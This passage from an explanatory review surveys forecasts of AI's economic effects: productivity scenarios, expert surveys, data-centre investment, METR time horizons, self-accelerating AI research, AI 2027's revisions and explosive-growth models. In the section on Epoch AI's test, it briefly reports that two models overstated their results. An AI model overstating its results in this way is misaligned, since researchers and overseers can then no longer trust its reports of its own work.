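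The formula estimates a one-time rise in the level of productivity, so slower adoption means a smaller boost to annual growth. If adoption took twenty years instead of ten, Aghion and Bunel's estimate of that boost would fall to 0.34 percentage points a year. Baily, Byrne and colleagues also expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but warn that firms have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

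### Forecasts by Goldman Sachs and the consultancies

The best-known task-based forecast came from Goldman Sachs in 2023. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI could eventually automate about 25% of work tasks in advanced economies. They assumed that displaced workers would find other jobs and that people would use some of the time they saved for new tasks. Under these assumptions, AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years of widespread adoption. In the long run, it could raise world GDP by as much as 15%.

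They used this 1.5-point estimate to build a much lower forecast, in which AI adds 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034 and an average of 0.3 points in other developed economies. One reason for the gap is that ordinary growth forecasts already include technical progress, much of it from computing in recent decades, so adding all of AI's contribution would count some of it twice. They also expect underlying productivity growth to keep slowing and firms to adopt AI gradually. The 1.5 points is AI's gross contribution, and the 0.4 is what it adds to a forecast that already assumed some innovation. Anyone who adds a task-based estimate to the usual 2% growth rate has to decide whether the estimate is gross or net of the innovation already in that rate.

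Briggs and Kodnani expected no measurable effect on US GDP before 2027, so the forecast has not yet faced a test.

Three consultancies published large estimates before generative AI was widely used. In 2016, Accenture forecast that AI could double annual growth in 12 developed economies by 2035 and raise it from 2.6% to 4.6% in the United States. PwC estimated in 2017 that AI could make world GDP up to 14% larger in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. In 2018, McKinsey's research institute estimated a gain of $13 trillion by 2030, or about 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

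None of these forecasts has reached its date, but AI's effect so far looks well below the PwC and McKinsey figures. Growth of 1.2 extra points in every year since 2018 would have made the world economy about 10% larger by now, and nobody has found an effect close to that size. McKinsey did expect a slow start and a much larger contribution by 2030, so its forecast is a hockey stick whose steep part is still to come. If AI has so far raised world GDP by 1%, it would have to add about three points to growth in each of the next four years to reach PwC's 14%.

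The accuracy of PwC's and McKinsey's forecasts will still be open to dispute in 2030, because both compare the economy with a hypothetical one without AI, which statisticians can't measure. Accenture's forecast is easier to check because it predicts that the US economy will grow 4.6% in 2035.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues extend the task-based method to wages, investment and unemployment. They estimate how the US economy would look at the start of 2030 under scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. GDP would be 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher, respectively, than without AI. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions.

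| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
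| New human tasks per task automated | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth, year to January 2030 | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Three inputs account for most of the gap in TFP between the modest and extreme scenarios: what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. Each input, measured as the formula requires, is 2.5 to 3 times as high in the extreme scenario, and the three ratios multiply to a factor of 20.

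GDP rises by more than TFP because automation requires more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than without AI. Capital earns 40% of income in the model, so the extra capital adds about 5.5 points to GDP, compared with about three from TFP. Slightly higher unemployment reduces the total a little. The extreme scenario needs, less than four years after the starting point, 56% more capital than the economy would otherwise have had.

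Hulten's theorem is only approximate for savings this large. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, while the full model gives 13.4%. The full model's figure is lower because Korinek and colleagues treat tasks as weak links, meaning that people cannot easily substitute one task for another. When AI makes some tasks very cheap, a growing share of spending therefore goes to the tasks it has not improved, and further savings on the cheap tasks matter less.

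There is some evidence for the starting values. The 14% comes from records of what people use Claude for at work. The 10% is a judgement based on a government survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, and it is lower than 18% because firms that use AI do so for only some of their tasks. The productivity gains are based on field trials and leading firms. Anthropic researchers had used conversations with Claude to estimate a far larger gain, equal to doing a task about five times as fast. The starting gains are roughly a quarter of that on the logarithmic scale the model uses.

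The values for 2030 are assumptions. The share of all work done with AI would have to grow 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario, but only triple to reach the modest one. Capability and use follow logistic curves still in their early, steep phase, and multiplying them makes the path of GDP bend more sharply than either curve. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

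The effect on wages depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. When AI takes over a task, the income that workers earned from it goes to the owners of the machines. If firms can easily build more data centres and equipment, competition keeps the return on capital down and workers get most of the benefit of higher productivity. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more, and they may take more than the whole gain, so that wages fall. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 3, meaning that the capital stock grows by 3% when the price of renting capital rises by 1%.

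| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, substantial scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| GDP, extreme scenario | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |

All figures are relative to an economy without AI. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an AI boom. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that an elasticity of 3 is higher than past saving behaviour would imply over five years, but argue that investors around the world finance computing capacity and builders can complete it within a year or two. If they are wrong about that, average wages could fall even while GDP grows at a record rate.

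The average also obscures differences between occupations. In the extreme scenario, wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 33.6% higher. Overall unemployment reaches 11.9%. These estimates leave out robots, which could compete with the workers who gain.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what was visible in the data. Several reviewers said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Faster research adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030 in every scenario, partly because the model omits some of the ways automation and research could reinforce each other.

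### What economists expect

Most economists expect growth much closer to the modest scenario. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in all four groups was 2.5% annual growth.

The economists expected AI to keep improving. On average they gave a 47% chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI completes five-day coding tasks and runs laboratories with some supervision, and 14% to rapid progress, in which AI matches competent chief executives and robots can do nearly all housework and factory work. For the rapid scenario, the economists' median growth forecast was 3.5%, and Karger and colleagues put the figure for experts in general at around 4%.

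The survey's rapid scenario involves more powerful technology than the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which covers only office and professional work. Yet the model produces growth of 15.4%, more than four times the economists' forecast. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress is 1% to 7%, so the top of the range is less than half the model's figure. In their written explanations, they pointed to slow adoption, tasks that still need people, shortages of chips and power, and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

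Some of these objections concern assumptions that Korinek and colleagues set by hand. They assume that firms will do 60% of the affected work with AI by 2030, which the economists evidently consider far too fast. The argument from precedent is weaker, because no country has had such technology before. The absence of double-digit growth in rich countries is therefore weak evidence of what the technology would do.

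### Investment and productivity so far

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because building data centres is itself economic activity. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore recommend tracking whether AI's effects remain concentrated in investment or spread to productivity and jobs.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman entered the excess into the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect is small partly because GDP counts only what a country produces, and he assumes that American firms import 75% of the extra equipment and construction. Higher interest rates also discourage other investment,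 such as housing.

The boom in AI shares has encouraged people to spend more. Including this spending doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6%. If the data centre boom and the gains in AI shares both disappeared, growth would fall in Furman's simulation by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. He leaves out any productivity gains from AI. He thinks a small gain is starting to appear, but calls the signs debatable.

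Output per hour in the United States grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. But Carollo and colleagues conclude in their November 12 paper that most of the improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Spending on AI has had a clearer effect on prices, because demand for memory chips and other data centre parts has been strong enough to raise overall inflation.

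The most suggestive evidence of a gain comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so growth six points above normal could add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

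Part of that comes from data centres, which are in the sector and need a lot of equipment and few people. Building more of them raises output per worker even if nobody uses AI to work more efficiently. TFP figures would separate this effect from gains in efficiency, but output per worker does not.

The Anthropic Institute's inputs for mid-2026 imply that AI has raised US TFP by 0.25–0.4% since 2024. That is already a third to a half of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years, which suggests that his estimate is too low. But the inputs are based on how much people use AI and how much it helped in trials, not on measured national output, and a gain that small is hard to distinguish from normal swings in productivity. The larger effect in the substantial scenario would be easier to see, since growth reaches 5.4% in the year to January 2030, compared with 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the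 dot-com boom.

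## Forecasts of AI speeding up AI research

Faster research plays only a small part in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Forecasters who expect far steeper growth usually start with AI research, since better AI can help people build still better AI. They fit a trend to a measure of AI's abilities and choose a level at which AI could replace its developers. The trend gives a date for reaching that level, which they then move earlier because they expect AI to do a growing share of the development work before then.

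### Extending a trend in capability

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of software and research tasks by timing skilled people on them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to a review of METR's study on the blog emptysqua.re, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of nearly two hours.

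According to METR's updated figures, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The table extends both trends from a horizon of two hours in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. In the last row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) | Horizon reaches one working year (2,000 hours) |
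|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 131 days | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 131 days at first, then 10% shorter each time | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 |

The choice of curve and threshold moves the forecast date by more than three years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. New measurements are also getting less informative. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its revised test has relatively few tasks that are hard for the newest models.

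Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the best models of September 2026 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's measure at an 80% success rate. From OpenAI's data on its own internal work, he derives a horizon 1/133 as long, or about 12 minutes. The two numbers are not fully comparable, because some jobs that employees give an AI are vague or impossible, and a person might not finish 80% of them either. METR bases its task lengths on people who succeeded. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, and these differences in measurement do not explain that as easily.

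Pretraining loss can track AI progress without a supply of hard tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of losses on a fixed set of text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

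*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

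The new rate may not last. A LessWrong user called gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. In support of this, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved greatly in that period because of training after pretraining, which loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and made the same point about later training.

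METR's researchers have also noted that two broader capability indices show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

### When faster research feeds on itself

To add the effect of AI doing research, forecasters usually borrow an equation from the economics of growth. Let A be the quality of AI software, R the research effort and g the growth rate of A:

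g = k R^l A^(−b)

Here k is a constant. The exponent l allows for duplicated work. If l is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the growth rate. The exponent b allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the higher it is, the less growth the same effort brings as A rises. If R stays fixed, growth slows, so companies have to keep adding researchers to maintain the growth rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research, so R = cA, where c is a constant. Substituting this gives:

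g = k c^l A^(l−b)

If l is greater than b, the growth rate rises with A and the curve is hyperbolic, with e = l − b. If l equals b, growth is exponential. If l is less than b, the growth rate falls even though AI is improving itself.

The ratio l/b can be estimated from past growth. When growth is steady, the effects of rising R and rising A must cancel, so l/b equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Tadepalli lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The table shows both cases, assuming that l is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one year.

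| | Computer chess | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| l/b | 0.83 | 1.89 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% longer | 15% shorter |
| Time for a thousandfold improvement | 14 years | 5.3 years |
| A becomes infinite | Never | After 6.6 years |

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years (Moore's law) took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, a ratio (l/b) of about 5. If chips had done their own research at that ratio, progress would have accelerated sharply.

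The American economy as a whole falls below the threshold. Bloom and colleagues found that it must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady, while TFP takes roughly 45 years to double, which makes l/b about 0.3. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion in AI research, and the outcome depends on how closely that research resembles chipmaking.

For AI research, Tadepalli divides growth in the efficiency of AI models (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by growth in research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07, barely above the threshold. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's model has a second condition: AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough, because tasks that still need people limit overall progress. The central estimate for this condition, based partly on the growth of time horizons, is 3.45, which meets it comfortably. Both conditions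 hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Better data on efficiency would narrow the uncertainty most.

The equation also assumes that any amount of research effort can be useful at the same time. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find each improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Better tools, such as accurate simulators, let more people work usefully in parallel.

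The result depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual equation still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep it rising. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but says economists have barely studied how fast these tools improve. He proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

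Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that each round of improvement takes time. If that time has a fixed minimum, growth can be faster than exponential, but A can't become infinite in a finite time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two major obstacles, the months it can take to train a new model and the limited computing power for experiments. Forethought thinks more efficient algorithms could ease both, since they have reduced the computing power needed for training and experiments in the past.

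### How much AI speeds up research now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings by its own models, and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so neither figure is a neutral measure of research work.

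These figures also don't measure how much faster AI is improving. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (the original 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9).

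METR's estimate is the best available, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

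Anthropic's speed-up may have come from a change in training rather than from AI assistance. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic got the same one-time boost a year later. Epoch AI also found that three of four capability measures sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI assistance now matters more. Anthropic's pace should settle at its new level if nostalgebraist is right, but keep rising as the models improve if AI assistance is the main cause.

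The amount of code AI writes is a poor substitute for such measurements. Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). METR's estimate of the increase in the pace of progress is less than a twentieth of that. Researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. If coding is 30% of a research project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 70% as long, a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

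More code can also create more work for reviewers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents increased the amount of code but not the amount of finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. When code is easier to produce, programmers also write things that were previously not worth the effort, so the average line contributes less.

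AI is also much weaker at inventing new methods than at routine engineering. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

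An earlier METR test was based on a public contest to speed up the training of a small model. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 made a genuine improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but most of them only adjusted settings.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most influential forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, matches the best AI researchers by August and far surpasses people at everything by the end of the year. The forecasters dated the first milestone by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. For the later ones, they estimated how long people would need to make each advance and divided by the speed-up from AI, which they put at about 5 times for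 the automated programmer and 25 times for the automated researcher. At an average speed-up of 10 times, four years of human research would take less than five months.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal criticized the forecast's curve fitting. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Such a curve becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, which is 3.6 years if the first doubling takes 131 days, whether the horizon starts at two seconds or two hours. Much of the forecast therefore came from the choice of curve rather than the data on current models.

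The forecasters expected doublings to get shorter because later ones may require less new skill. A person who can manage a one-year project, for example, can probably manage a two-year one. An infinite horizon would then mean that AI can do tasks of any length as well as people can. This is a sensible argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't justify the figure of 10%.

The forecasters revised their model and moved their dates back. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, put even odds on AI being able to replace a company's programmers by late 2029, more than two years after the scenario's date. In April he moved this to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). (The scenario had described a plausible fast course of events, and his median was already later than 2027 when it came out.)

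In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures in their AI 2027 scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised in July to about 75%. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Giving every prediction equal weight, instead of every category, raises the original mean to 75% and the median to 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

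In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive timeline, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

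METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. A speed-up of 1.7 times from AI put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure that matters most for the steep part of the scenario. In Kokotajlo's version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched that speed-up, the median date for the automated researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, based on the recent pace of progress, the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated, or employees' estimates of how much AI helped them.

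These methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that, its contribution is 1.24 times, which conflicts far less with the August model.

Even if the larger figure is correct, progress may not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that acceleration will then continue. A doubling of speed shows that shortages of computing power have not yet cancelled the benefit of extra AI labour, but they could still do so later.

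### How earlier forecasters did

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to score 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was already 50%.

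The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency when it scored its 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions. On questions about three AI benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025; superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. The sample is small, with four questions that all concern fast-moving benchmarks, but participants underestimated progress on every one.

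Forecasters who follow AI closely have sometimes overestimated its progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought it plausible that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, faster than the long-run average of about 210 days but too slowly to reach eight hours by August.

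Kokotajlo's first long forecast, written in 2021 about the years up to 2026, did much better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the date might mistake it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. That is a good reason to take his later forecasts seriously, but people singled out the essay after it had come true, and nobody has scored all the similar essays that did not come true.

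## Economic models in which growth becomes explosive

Faster AI research would speed up the whole economy only if better AI also raised the output of factories, hospitals and building sites. Economists study this link with growth models in which machines take over human work, and in some of these models the growth rate rises without limit. Supporters and critics of the explosive growth hypothesis agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about how soon machines could do nearly all tasks and how much the economy depends on the remaining ones.

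### Machines that can build more machines

The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, combines the production formula Y = A K^α L^(1−α) with a rule for how capital builds up:

growth rate of capital = s(Y/K) − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose capital is worth 2.5 years of output, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. New investment then equals 8% of the capital stock (20% divided by 2.5), so capital grows by 3% a year. If capital doubles while technology and the number of workers stay the same, output rises by only 26%, because α is about a third. New investment is then 5.04% of the capital stock, barely more than the 5% that wears out, so growth nearly stops.

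Each extra machine adds less output than the one before because there are too few people to work with it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

If machines could do everything workers do, the production formula would become Y = BK, where B is output per unit of capital. Doubling the machines would double output, so Y/K would no longer fall, and the economy would grow at sB − δ indefinitely. With the numbers above, that is 3% a year without any new workers or better technology. Growth would be much faster if machines were cheap relative to what they produce. If a machine produced output worth its own cost in a year, B would be 1 and growth would be 15%; if it did so in about seven months, growth would be 30%.

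Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) see this ability to add AI workers quickly as a main reason to expect explosive growth. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. A simulation by RAND gives a much smaller effect. Annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher (median 2.6) with AI that completely replaces workers than with AI that only assists them. RAND treats these figures as an upper bound because they assume that companies can deploy such systems safely.

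In the model so far, growth is fast but steady. It becomes explosive when machines also do research, because research raises B, which raises the growth rate. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who traces this to the "nonrivalry of ideas", meaning that any number of factories can use the same invention at once. Twice as many machines produce twice as much with existing technology, and they also invent better technology, so output more than doubles.

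This loop can produce an explosion even when ideas get harder to find. The previous section's condition, that l must exceed b, applied to AI doing research on a fixed stock of computers. In a fully automated economy, the number of machines grows, which can make up for diminishing returns to research. Suppose l is 1 and b is 3, which roughly matches American economic history, and a constant share of output goes to research. Eventually, each time the number of machines rises eightfold, technology doubles, and the growth rate doubles with it.

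Explosive growth could still take decades after full automation. If the economy in the example above were fully automated today and technology initially improved by 1% a year, growth would start at 4%, pass 10% after about 34 years and become infinite after nearly 70. A forecast of explosive growth within a decade therefore also requires machines that are far more productive for their cost than today's capital, or that do research much faster than people do.

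### A network of research sectors

Full automation is a demanding assumption. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth can become explosive without it. Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips let AI companies run more experiments, and better AI helps engineers design chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

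A simplified version with two research sectors, software and chips, shows how the condition works. The effective size of the AI workforce depends on how efficient the software is, how good the chips are and how much money people spend on them. Suppose the workforce grows by 1%. If AI does all software research, software efficiency rises by that sector's ratio l/b, as a percentage. If AI does a share f of chip research, chips improve by f times the ratio for chips. If AI also does a share f of the work in the rest of the economy, output rises by about f percent, and so does spending on chips. Growth explodes if these effects add up to more than the original 1%:

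(l/b for software) + f × (l/b for chips) + f > 1

The table uses ratios from the previous section: 0.83 for computer chess, 0.45 for the low end of Tadepalli's range for AI research, and 5 for chips.

| l/b, software | l/b, chips | Automation outside software research (f) | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 5 | 0% | 0.83 | Slows |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5% | 1.13 | Explodes |
| 0.83 | 1 | 5% | 0.93 | Slows |
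| 0.45 | 5 | 5% | 0.75 | Slows |
| 0.45 | 5 | 10% | 1.05 | Explodes |

A little automation elsewhere can thus push a software loop over the threshold when it would otherwise fade. Most of this effect comes from chips, where research has yielded unusually high returns. If chipmakers are now reaching physical limits and the ratio has fallen to 1, the same 5% is not enough.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, the date at which its equations give infinite output, within six years. A single sector just above the threshold would take longer, about 26 years with a ratio of 1.13, an l of 0.5 and a first doubling that takes one year.

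The six-year figure therefore depends on how quickly software and chips are improving at the start, how strongly returns diminish in each sector, how much research is duplicated, what share of tasks AI does and what share of output goes back into research. Economists have measured few of these well. The starting pace is the easiest to observe, but it partly reflects spending on computers, which has grown much faster than the economy and can't keep doing so indefinitely.

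The simplified condition also assumes that AI's share of the work stays useful however cheap that work becomes. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks in the tasks people still do don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The second condition in Tadepalli's model is also that AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE applies the same logic to the world economy. Investors buy chips and pay for AI research. Together these create a growing AI workforce that can do a rising share of tasks. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that in the default version, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth of 30% a year requires AI that can do 50–70% of them.

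The default version also shows growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. To see what might slow growth, they added uncertainty among investors, the tendency of AI companies to invest too little because others share the benefits, and an assumption that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years of the twentieth century.

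GATE's results fit current investment badly. They imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, which is about 30 times Furman's estimate of what Americans now spend on data centres in a year. Adding the extra constraints reduces the figure only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that investment is too low, though they accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. The second explanation is at least as likely, because GATE omits the time firms need to adopt AI and the robots that manual work would require, both of which would reduce the return on buying so many chips at once.

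Some of GATE's omissions lower its growth projections. The model leaves out growth in total factor productivity and rules out the fastest kinds of software self-improvement.

### Weak links

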